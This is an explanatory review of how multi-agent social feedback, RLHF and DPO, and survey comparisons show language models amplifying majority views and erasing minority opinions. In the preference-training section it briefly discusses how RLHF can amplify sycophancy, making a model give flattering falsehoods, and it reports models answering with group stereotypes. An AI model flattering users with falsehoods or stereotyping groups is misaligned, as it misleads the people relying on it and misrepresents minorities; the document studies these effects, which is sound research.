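# How Social Feedback Amplifies Demographic and Cultural Bias in Language Models and Crowds Out Minority Opinions

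## What bias, minority opinion and social feedback mean here

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting how a text is likely to continue. Developers and researchers now often run many copies of a model together and give each copy social feedback, which is information about what the other copies have produced, such as an average score, a vote count or a partner's last choice. The worry is that this feedback can turn a slight leaning from the model's training or instructions into the position of the whole group, and that minority opinions disappear in the process.

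In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) had a hundred copies of OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini rate a film called *Norma*, one after another, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each copy played a different character and was given the average of the ratings so far. Ratings of 6 or more counted as positive, and 5 or less as negative. The ratings were mixed early on, but then one side got slightly ahead, its lead grew quickly, and the other side dwindled until it had, in the researchers' description, fallen silent. When the characters rated the same film without seeing the average, neither positive nor negative ratings came to dominate.

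All the pressure came from one line in the instructions, which read "Movie average rating" followed by a number; the copies did not argue with each other. Each copy rated only once, so no dissenter changed a rating it had already given, but the later copies gave different ratings from the ones their characters might otherwise have led to.

An *agent* is a language model with a task, and often a character and a memory, that takes turns acting with others. Its *persona* is the description of that character. A *collective signal* is any information an agent gets about what others chose or think, in this case the running average. *Conformity* is how far an agent moves its answer toward the answers it is shown.

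### Where a model's leaning comes from

At each step, a language model computes a score for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To turn these scores into probabilities, the program raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If only two answers matter, A with score a and B with score b, the probability of A is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). If a is 0.2 higher than b, A gets about 55% and B about 45%. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's leanings this way, rescaling the scores for the two words an agent may choose between so that they add up to one.

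Outsiders usually cannot see the scores of the strongest commercial models, so they have to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, put each question to each model a hundred times, in a fresh session every time, and counted the answers. A hundred answers are enough to reveal a strong preference but may not be enough to reveal a slight one, because the margin of error around 55% is about ten points either way. Reducing that margin to five points takes nearly four hundred answers.

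The scores come first from *pretraining*, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts well how books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting model to an author who has to keep many characters in mind, because continuing a forum thread well requires some picture of the people in it. The more common an opinion is in a certain kind of text, the more likely it becomes as a continuation of that kind of text, though even a rare opinion normally keeps some probability.

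A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to talk to. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a half-sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then runs on into governors, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Part of that further training is *preference training*, which adjusts a model toward answers that human raters prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model to answer questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimization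 (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. According to Lambert, preference training mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to write down. But raters judge whole answers, including their content, so if most raters prefer answers that express a common view, training can make the model more likely to express that view and less likely to express others.

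Everything described so far happens before anyone types a word. The *prompt*, the text the model receives when someone uses it, changes which continuations are probable without changing the trained model. Marks and colleagues call this conditioning, in the probability-theory sense. A persona is part of the prompt and works the same way. One persona in the film experiment describes a computer enthusiast who wants friendly software for monitoring a processor and memory. Placing it before a film's plot summary makes some ratings more likely and others less likely. A collective signal is also part of the prompt, so this kind of social feedback does not change the trained model, and removing the line with the average restores the old probabilities.

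The last term is *sampling temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is. The program divides every score by the temperature before it computes probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.1, the score gap of 0.2 becomes 2, and an agent that favoured A by 55 to 45 now gives A about 88% of the time. A low temperature therefore makes a slight leaning look firm even without social feedback. This matters for interpreting results on conformity, including those of Zhong and colleagues, who ran their agents at 0.1. But temperature can't fully explain the *Norma* result, because the ratings stayed mixed at the same temperature without the average.

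### From one agent's leaning to the group's

"Bias" in this literature means a statistical leaning away from a reference point. Where two options are equally good, as when agents earn points merely for picking the same word, that point is 50%. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes an opinion as a subjective view, as opposed to a statement whose truth does not depend on who holds it. There is no reason why people's opinions should split evenly on capital punishment or on a film, so for such questions researchers compare the model with people. *Representativeness* is how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of answers in a human population. Starnini and colleagues also point out that a scale from 1 to 10 has no midpoint, although many respondents may treat 5 as one. The prompt in the film experiment labels 5 as mediocre or unsure, but the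 analysis counts it as negative.

Now suppose that agents choose A 55% of the time when asked alone. This leaning, which an agent shows before seeing any other agent's answer, is the *individual bias*. Suppose also that 1,000 groups of these agents interact until each group agrees, and that 950 groups settle on A and 50 on B. The *collective bias*, which is the leaning of the group's outcome after its members have interacted, is then 95% toward A. *Amplification* means that the collective bias points the same way as the individual bias and is stronger, as it is here. Agents chose B 45% of the time when asked alone, but none still choose it in the 950 groups that settled on A.

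Majority voting can make a group's decisions far more lopsided than its members' opinions, even without conformity. If 101 agents vote without seeing one another's votes, each with a 55% chance of choosing A, then A wins a majority about 84% of the time. With about 270 agents, A wins about 95% of the time. Close to 45% of the agents still vote for B, so the minority opinion remains visible in the individual votes. B disappears from the answers only if agents move toward what others have said.

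Flint and colleagues measure both quantities much as in the example. Individual bias is the probability that an agent chooses a word while its memory is still empty, and collective bias is the share of 1,000 simulated groups that reach consensus on that word. They find amplification, but also two other patterns. Sometimes agents with no individual bias form groups that nearly always settle on the same option, which they call bias induction, and sometimes groups settle on the option the agents had at first disfavoured (reversal). Only amplification supports the idea that interaction magnifies a bias already in the model. Reversal is evidence against it, and induction would be a different kind of problem, since testing the agents one at a time could not reveal it. They also caution that their notion of bias is internal to the game their agents play and does not directly measure whether a model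 departs from human values.

### Minority opinions and minority groups

Minority opinions are easily confused with minority groups. A *minority opinion* is a view held by a small share of the people or agents asked, whoever they are. A *minority group* is a demographic or cultural group that is small or has little power in a society, and its members need not agree about anything.

The same line of experiments shows that a process can eliminate the opinion held by few while favouring the word for a minority group. In the preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) let groups of 24 agents converge on one of two words, such as "American" or "Mexican". The agents leaned toward "Mexican" when alone, and interaction strengthened that leaning, so "American" was the minority opinion that lost ground. With "straight" and "gay", agents running on Llama 3.1 leaned toward "straight" when alone, but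 groups of six or more switched to "gay". These choices are weak evidence of social attitudes, because the agents score by matching their partner and "Mexican" is only a token in the game.

The two can also occur together. If members of a group tend to share a view, and the group is small or speaks less, then anything that makes rare views rarer will do the same to theirs. Some of the clearest figures on who speaks less come from the theory the film experiment is named after.

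### The spiral of silence

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who directed a polling institute in Allensbach, West Germany, set out her theory of public opinion in 1974. In *The Spiral of Silence*, she begins by arguing that people monitor the opinions around them with a "quasi-statistical organ", judging which views are common, how strongly others hold them, and which are gaining support. Their overall impression is the perceived climate of opinion, which may be wrong.

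Drawing on the conformity experiments of Solomon Asch and Stanley Milgram, she also assumes that most people fear isolation and care more about avoiding it than about their own judgment. People therefore speak freely when they believe their view is dominant or gaining support, but grow unsure of themselves and say less when they believe it is losing support. When a view's current standing differs from its expected future, she holds that the expected future determines whether people speak.

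In the last step, because one side talks and the other keeps quiet, people hear the first view more often than its real share of support would warrant. That view then seems more popular, so more people on the other side fall silent, which makes it seem more popular still.

Noelle-Neumann tested parts of this theory in surveys of 1,000 to 2,000 people each, mostly from 1971 and 1972. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine a long train journey where other passengers started discussing a controversial subject, and to say whether they would join in. Among respondents who expected socialism to take hold in West Germany, 53% of those who welcomed it said they would join the discussion, compared with 28% of those who saw it as a danger. The less willing group was larger, with 388 respondents to 229. The gap remained among people with little interest in politics, so political interest alone does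 not explain it. According to the theory, people stay silent when they feel that they are outnumbered or soon will be, whether or not they are right.

Willingness to talk also varied with sex and occupation. Across several topics, 45% of men and 29% of women would have joined the conversation, although women made up more of the sample. The figure was 47% for executives and senior civil servants and 28% for unskilled workers. Opponents of the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss were exceptions to the pattern. They were clear minorities, between 17% and 25% of respondents, but were at least as ready to speak as the majority. Noelle-Neumann suggests that a long struggle can leave a hard core of people who no longer mind being isolated.

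Later research on people supports the theory, but the average effect is small. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people perceive for their opinion and how willing they are to express it, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in willingness. The link was no weaker online than offline. It was strongest, at 0.34, when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that touch their own lives, which fits fairly well with the theory's emphasis on fear of isolation.

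The spiral of silence is a theory about change over time, so a correlation at one moment cannot establish it. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, notes that few studies have tested the claim about change, and reports that a three-wave survey about unemployment supports it. Juncosa (2025), in a doctoral thesis on online political talk, finds that people rely heavily on their perceptions when they decide whether to speak. *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers by Learning from the Feedback of Others* simulates people who learn from approval and disapproval whether speaking out is worthwhile. In this model, a slight increase in *homophily*, the tendency to be linked to others who resemble oneself, can even be enough for a close-knit minority to silence the majority.

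Language models have no known counterpart to the fear in the second step. Zhong and colleagues stress this and ask whether text prediction alone can produce the same pattern. An agent that must return a number from 1 to 10 also cannot stay silent and keep its opinion to itself, as a person on the train can. The nearest thing it has to a private opinion is the answer it gives when the collective signal is absent.

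### The claim under examination

In a study published in October 2025, Zhong and colleagues write that if the initial prompt or the training data carry demographic, political or cultural biases, the spiral "may magnify those biases and further marginalize minority opinions". They list this as a potential risk but did not test it. Their agents rated films, and they did not measure demographic, political or cultural leanings before and after the agents saw the average.

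The sentence contains two predictions that need different evidence. Testing whether interaction magnifies a bias means comparing a demographic, political or cultural leaning in agents asked alone with the same leaning in group outcomes. Testing whether interaction marginalizes minority opinions means counting how many agents still express the rarer view at the end. Both effects occurred in the groups that settled on "Mexican", where the word "American" disappeared.

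## How preference training enlarges the share of majority views

The pooled judgements of the raters whose choices developers used in preference training shape an agent's answers long before it sees an average film rating. Both are collective signals, but the raters' judgements have changed the model itself, so nothing a user types removes their effect.

### From raters' choices to the model's answers

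Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. Raters compare the model's answers two at a time and pick one each time, so the 60/40 split shows up only in how often they pick A.

The developers then fit one reward model to everybody's choices. It gives each answer a number, the reward. If A has reward a and B has reward b, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters will prefer A with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), which is also how a language model turns word scores into probabilities. Given enough choices, the best fit is the one whose prediction equals the actual share p of raters who prefer A. That fixes the gap between the rewards:

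a − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a 60/40 split, the gap between the two rewards is about 0.41. So far no information about the minority's share has been lost, since anyone could recover the split from that gap.

If the developers then trained the language model only to maximize reward, it would eventually give A every time, because any probability left on B lowers the average reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that this happens even when raters split 51 to 49. A perfect reward model would not prevent this. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces the problem to the goal itself, which is to produce the single best text rather than a range of good ones.

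Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its size is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new model gives every answer the same probability as the starting model did and grows as the two drift apart. Let q₀ be the starting model's probability of giving A, and q the probability after training. Training looks for the q that maximises

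q·a + (1 − q)·b − β·[q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

The first two terms are the average reward, and the square bracket holds the KL divergence. At the maximum the slope with respect to q is zero, which gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + (a − b)/β

Putting ln(p/(1 − p)) in place of a − b and taking exponentials gives the result:

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent formula and note that it also covers DPO because DPO has the same optimum.

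If the starting model is neutral, q₀ is one half and the first factor is 1, so the trained model's odds of giving A equal the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If raters favor A 60/40, their odds are 1.5. With β = 0.1, the trained model's odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often a neutral starting model gives the majority answer after training.

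| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Dividing the reward gap by β works like a low sampling temperature, and the two effects compound. For a single-word answer, a model trained with β = 0.1 and sampled at a temperature of 0.1 gives results like those in the last column of the table.

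Smaller views fare even worse when there are more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With β = 0.1 and a neutral start, the formula gives the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the model's answers, leaving less than 0.01% for the three options that 45% of people prefer.

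These figures describe the end point of ideal training, and actual training may stop well short of it. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to have stopped its training early, which limits the effect without removing its cause. Developers also rarely collect enough choices on one pair of answers to measure how raters split, so the reward model must estimate the split from similar pairs. And a model can present two views in a single answer, which many raters may prefer to either view alone. The 98% figure is a reasonable guide to the direction in which training shifts a model's answers, but it is probably a poor forecast of how often a given chatbot will voice a given opinion.

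### The starting model's own leaning

Starting models are rarely neutral, and the first factor in the formula carries their leaning into the trained model. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A but the starting model gives A only 10% of the time. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the trained model gives A about 14% of the time, which is still close to the starting rate. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), it gives A about 86% of the time, which exaggerates the raters' majority. Because the starting model's leaning differs from question to question, no single β reproduces the raters' split on every question.

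Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which training nearly erases a minority preference, *preference collapse*. If the starting model's probability of giving B is close to zero, multiplying the odds by any ordinary reward leaves that probability close to zero, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family does not remove the bias.

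Their experiments, now of historical interest, used two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and a public set of preference data with 112,000 training examples. For each test prompt, they generated two answers and compared the starting model's relative probabilities for the two with the reward model's. The starting model's were very often near 0 or 1, while the reward model's were spread much more evenly. Collapse occurs under this condition. But the researchers suspect that answer length explains much of the difference, because each additional word lowers an answer's probability, so a long answer and a short one can have enormously different probabilities regardless of their content. The experiment is therefore good evidence that starting models strongly favor one of two texts, but weak evidence that this reflects a preference between opinions.

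*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines where in training models lose variety. It uses Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy from every stage, and measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, across 15 tasks. One line of models first learns to imitate reasoning written by two teacher models. It lost 62% of its original variety in that stage and only 4% more in DPO. Another line, which learns from a broader mix of sources, lost 38% in imitation and 23% in DPO. In the end the two lines kept 38% and 34% of their original variety.

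So preference training is not the only cause of the narrowing, and in one of the two lines it is a minor one. Imitation may already have narrowed the starting model before the formula applies, and the formula then carries that narrowing forward through q₀. The line with two teachers lost even more variety, 78%, on PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics. The sampled answers still contradicted one another there, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real range of stances or incoherence. A measure of variety also does not show whose views remain, so surveys are needed to find that out.

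Olmo 3 also shows how far current practice has moved from the textbook procedure. Some of its preference pairs come from judgements by a GPT model, and its final stage of reinforcement learning uses no KL penalty. That stage rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems, so there is no disagreement among raters for it to exaggerate. The pairs judged by a model are more troubling for minority opinions. The algebra stays the same, but p becomes the rate at which one model prefers A, which may have little to do with the share of people who prefer A.

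### Too few raters, or an objective that exaggerates

Minority views can lose out in preference training because the raters don't represent the population, or because the objective exaggerates a split that the raters do represent. Suppose that 40% of people prefer answer B to answer A, but only 30% of the raters do. If the model starts out giving both answers equally often and β = 0.1, the trained model gives B about 0.02% of the time. With a representative panel, it would give B 1.7% of the time, which is roughly eighty times as often but still far below 40%.

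Better recruitment of raters matters most when it changes which view is in the majority. If 55% of people prefer B but only 45% of the raters do, B is the minority view in training, which cuts its share to about 12%. This can easily happen to a minority group's views. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful and offensive text, describes an earlier argument that a majority vote may be systematically wrong when a statement targets a group that is a minority among the raters.

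Groups of raters differ, though perhaps less than one might expect. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. They then trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. On toxicity and emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings did better than those trained on conservatives' ratings by 5.0 percentage points. The models trained on White participants' ratings did better than those trained on Black participants' ratings by 4.7 points, and the models trained on women's ratings did better than those trained on men's by 3.4 points.

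Members of the same group also often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Recruiting more raters from a minority group therefore brings in several opinions, and the training objective can still reduce the share of the rarer ones.

Some rating errors are a further worry. Random errors tend to cancel out as raters' choices accumulate. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged stress could push many raters' choices in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that shift. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but present no data of their own.

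A single reward model also has to give each answer one score, even if two groups want opposite things. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to isolate this effect with 60 simulated raters and 971 comparisons. A third of the raters preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones, and raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85% of the time. The researchers fitted one simple reward model to the pooled choices and tested it on held-out raters. It correctly predicted 56.2% of choices in the group they label the majority, and 41.2% and 40.3% in the two they label minorities.

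The experiment shows that one reward model can serve conflicting tastes very unequally, which is a narrower conclusion than the "majority" label suggests. Each group had 20 raters, so the "majority" did not win by having more of them. The pooled model was right 46.9% of the time overall, which is worse than chance, so it may just have been a bad model. The preferences also concerned style, and the researchers never trained a language model on the rewards.

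### Changing the objective

The simplest fix would be to raise β, since a model that starts out neutral reproduces the raters' split exactly when β = 1. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that developers cannot raise β freely because a larger β also keeps the model close to its starting point, where its answers suit people less well.

Researchers disagree about what causes this collapse. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, even though the collapse would be total without it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* blames the goal of maximising average reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that when the penalty is weak, the optimum tends to concentrate on few answers with either forward or reverse KL divergence.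 These accounts can be reconciled. Maximising reward pulls the model toward one answer, and the usual penalty is too weak to prevent this but too indiscriminate to strengthen safely.

The penalty is blunt because it does two jobs. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the new model's answers are under the starting model, minus the entropy, which measures how varied the new answers are. Subtracting the penalty thus encourages resemblance and variety with the same weight β. Slocum and colleagues separate them in a method they call Soft Preference Learning, which gives variety its own weight α. Training then maximises the average reward, plus α times the entropy, minus β times the cross-entropy. For two answers the optimum becomes

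q/(1 − q) = (q₀/(1 − q₀))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α = 1 leaves the raters' odds unchanged, and a small β gives the starting model's preference little weight. For example, if the starting model favours A by 9 to 1 and β is 0.1, a 60/40 split among raters in favour of A becomes about 65/35.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared Soft Preference Learning with ordinary DPO at higher sampling temperatures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and variety on all nine pairs of measures, and it did better than more refined sampling methods on six of the nine. They also had each model write 32 responses to each of 60 political statements, and used GPT-4o-mini to grade how far each response agreed with the statement. The typical spread of positions was wider under Soft Preference Learning, with α set to twice β, than under ordinary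 DPO. DPO at a temperature of 1.4 reached a similar spread, but its responses broke down into strings of non-words.

That is encouraging, but a wider spread may not resemble the spread in any population, and the researchers did not compare the two. The setting is also far from proportional, since with β = 0.1 and α = 0.2 the formula still turns a 60/40 split into 88/12. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best between ordinary training and full proportionality, because quality falls as α grows.

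More varied output also lowers accuracy when a model gets only one try. On easy grade-school mathematics problems, a model trained with ordinary DPO solved 34% at the first attempt, while a more varied model, with α just a tenth larger than β, solved 24%. On hard problems with 128 attempts, the more varied model solved 58% and the ordinary one 49%. Variety helps when someone can check many attempts and keep the best, but a person who asks a chatbot one question sees only the first.

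Xiao and colleagues had earlier gone further by dropping the starting model from the objective. Their *preference matching* maximises the average reward plus the entropy, with a weight of exactly 1. They prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, this entropy term is the only regulariser that depends solely on an answer's probability and reproduces the preference split in the reward model. Without the starting model in the objective, however, OPT-1.3B produced unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training.

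A conditional version fixed this by applying the entropy term only to answers that are likely enough under the starting model, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. The researchers measured the divergence between the model's split and the reward model's on pairs of answers. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. In both cases the answers became more than twice as long and somewhat less predictable word by word. Their entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama-2-7B, even though the method rewards entropy. The researchers suggest that the cut-off concentrates the model on answers that were already likely. Matching the reward model more closely on pairs of answers evidently does not guarantee more variety overall.

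Another approach keeps DPO's objective but changes which answers it compares. Lanchantin and colleagues sample a pool of answers to a prompt and score them with a reward model. They use the rarest high-scoring answer as the preferred one and the most common low-scoring answer as the rejected one. When asked for a random person, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named that person Astrid more than 10% of the time. After training with the new pairs, its invented people were up to 45.6% more varied than after ordinary DPO, with no loss of quality. However, the method measures rarity among the model's own answers, so it does not distinguish a view that 40% of people hold from one that almost nobody holds.

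If developers know the split of answers they want, they can train for it directly. *MaD-RL* (2026) bases the reward on the gap between a target distribution and the frequencies of the model's sampled answers, which a program can count. GX-Chen and colleagues also propose defining a target distribution, with several peaks instead of one. For opinions, setting a target requires either a survey on that exact question or someone's decision about what the split should be.

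### Separate rewards for separate groups

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides methods for handling differing preferences into two families. Some use information about raters to learn a reward for each group or person, and others replace the single reward number with a distribution. Gopinadh and colleagues' remedy, Preference-Aware RLHF, resembles the first family but infers the groups from raters' choices. It represents each simulated rater by the average features of their preferred answers, sorts the raters into three clusters and fits a reward model to each cluster.

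Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%. The group labelled the majority gained 7.3 percentage points and the other two gained 27.6 and 32.8, which narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately well, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Real raters may be harder to sort, since the simulation was built with three distinct tastes.

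Using a separate reward for each group addresses conflict between groups, but not the exaggeration of the majority view within each group. If 85% of a group prefers concise answers and a developer trains a model on that group's reward with β = 0.1, the model will almost never give the kind of answer the other 15% prefer. Someone also has to decide which reward applies to which user. A wrong guess gives a user the majority view of a group they may not belong to, or whose majority they disagree with.

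### Should training preserve every minority preference?

Enlarging the majority's share can make a model safer. Suppose that 5% of raters prefer an abusive answer to a polite one. A model that matched its raters exactly would give the abusive answer one time in twenty, and few developers would release it. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that favors neither answer, preference training makes the abusive answer rarer than one in a trillion. It also suppresses false answers that a few raters mistake for true ones.

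Advocates of proportional training accept part of this. Xiao and colleagues want a model to match its raters only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. Slocum and colleagues concede that giving majorities some extra weight can help if disagreement comes from random error. In one of the data sets they use, raters disagree in 37% of cases, and Slocum and colleagues cite work that attributes much of this disagreement to noise.

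Karouzos and colleagues found that training removed many good answers along with the mistakes, in proportions that depended heavily on the task. They measured variety among the correct answers alone, using tasks where a program can check correctness. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among the correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, the figure was 38%.

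Preference training suppresses abuse only because raters reliably dislike it, but majorities can also be wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if a bad trait is overrepresented among high-reward answers, stronger optimisation makes it more common. If 60% of raters preferred a flattering falsehood to an unwelcome truth, the formula would put the falsehood in 98% of answers, just as it would for a harmless matter of taste.

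Some evidence suggests that keeping dissenting ratings in the training data makes models less toxic. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings in five ways, including using the majority vote and keeping every individual rating. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. This may be because a majority vote discards the ratings of a minority who notice the harm. It may also be because keeping every rating provides more training data, roughly three times as many labels with about three raters per answer. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

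The most workable approach is probably to filter out false and abusive answers first and aim for proportionality only among the rest. But someone has to decide which answers to filter out, and people disagree about which ones qualify. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) faces the same difficulty in grading whether a model changes its answer for a good reason. One annotator may see a principled revision where another sees capitulation, and a rubric that settles such cases in advance favors one of those judgments.

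## Whose opinions models give when asked survey questions

The formula for preference training predicts that majority views will gain ground, but not which views a particular model will give. To find out, researchers can ask the model questions from opinion polls and compare its answers with those of the people polled. Pollsters have already put thousands of questions to large samples and recorded each respondent's age, religion, party and other characteristics.

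### From answers to a score

Researchers measure how often a model chooses each option, either by reading the probabilities it assigns to the options or by asking the question repeatedly and counting the answers. A prompt containing only the question produces the model's default answers. If the prompt also assigns a persona, such as a Democrat or a Mongolian, the fair comparison is with that group's answers.

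Most studies then use one of two measures. The *Wasserstein distance* suits ordered answers, such as a scale from "agree" to "disagree". It is the least total movement of answers needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one step adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them by two steps adds 0.2. Dividing the distance by its largest possible value, the number of options minus one, puts it between 0 and 1. Studies usually measure representativeness as 1 minus this result, so a score of 1 is a perfect match.

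Suppose that 60% of people agree with a statement, 30% are neutral and 10% disagree. A model agrees 95% of the time, is neutral 5% of the time and never disagrees. With ordered answers, the effort equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals, which are 0.60 and 0.90 for people and 0.95 and 1.00 for the model:

score = 1 − (|0.60 − 0.95| + |0.90 − 1.00|) / 2 = 0.775

A score of about 0.78 sounds respectable, yet the opinion of one person in ten has vanished.

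The *Jensen–Shannon distance* does not depend on the order of the answers. It is the square root of the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. One minus this distance is 0.61 for the same model. The table compares this model with three other imaginary models that answer the same question.

| Model's answers (agree / neutral / disagree) | 1 − Wasserstein | 1 − Jensen–Shannon | Share that disagrees (people: 10%) |
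|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 / 0 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0% |
| 35 / 35 / 30 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 33% |
| 60 / 40 / 0 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0% |

Answering at random earns a Wasserstein score of 0.75, so a score of 0.78 is only slightly better than chance. The model that triples the smallest opinion scores the same as the one that erases it, and a model whose only error is to count every dissenter as neutral scores 0.95. On a five-point scale, moving a 10% opinion to the neighbouring answer lowers the score by only 0.025. Studies usually report an average over dozens or hundreds of questions, so a model could drop the rarest answer to every question and still look highly representative.

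How closely models appear to match people can also depend on the measure used. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models with human experts who answered a security survey. The models looked close to the experts under a Jensen–Shannon measure, but most looked far from them under a chi-square measure.

### The first two large comparisons

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced the method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They used 1,498 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to compare nine models, all now long out of date, with the US public and 60 groups within it. All 60 groups were closer in opinion to the public as a whole than any model was. The models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. Every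 model matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. One model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers matched the most common view among liberals and moderates, and left out the people who disagreed with that view.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to one model from the AI company Anthropic, using 2,556 questions from international surveys. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians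 chose it.

When asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model came closer to Russian opinion on average, but some answers were stereotypes. It called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time and acceptable 0.5% of the time. About 31% of Russians called it unacceptable and about 42% called it acceptable.

The models in these two studies got averages wrong, varied their answers too little and stereotyped groups. Later work makes it possible to distinguish these failures, which matters because they harm different people.

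### Wrong averages

Some recent models come close to national averages on many subjects. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The models' representativeness fell from 95.2% and 94.6% on questions that did not mention religion to 90.2% and 89.9% on questions that did. Shankar and colleagues conclude that models consistently fail to represent religious viewpoints, especially those of minorities.

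The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The drop of about five points appears in the Wasserstein score but not under the Jensen–Shannon measure, where both models were very slightly closer to the public on religious questions than on the rest. The number of options may explain part of the difference, because the same shift in answers lowers the Wasserstein score more when a question has fewer options. The scores also compare the models with whole national populations, so they are evidence about religion as a survey topic and don't show whether a model represents Muslims in India worse than Hindus.

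A model's estimates can also match a population's answers well on average by coincidence. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked the open model OLMo-3.1-32B to estimate, in percentages, how people answer questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, without naming a country. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia had the second-closest match to the model's estimates, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians spread their answers almost evenly over the options, and the model's estimates were also flat, so they would match any population with similarly divided answers.

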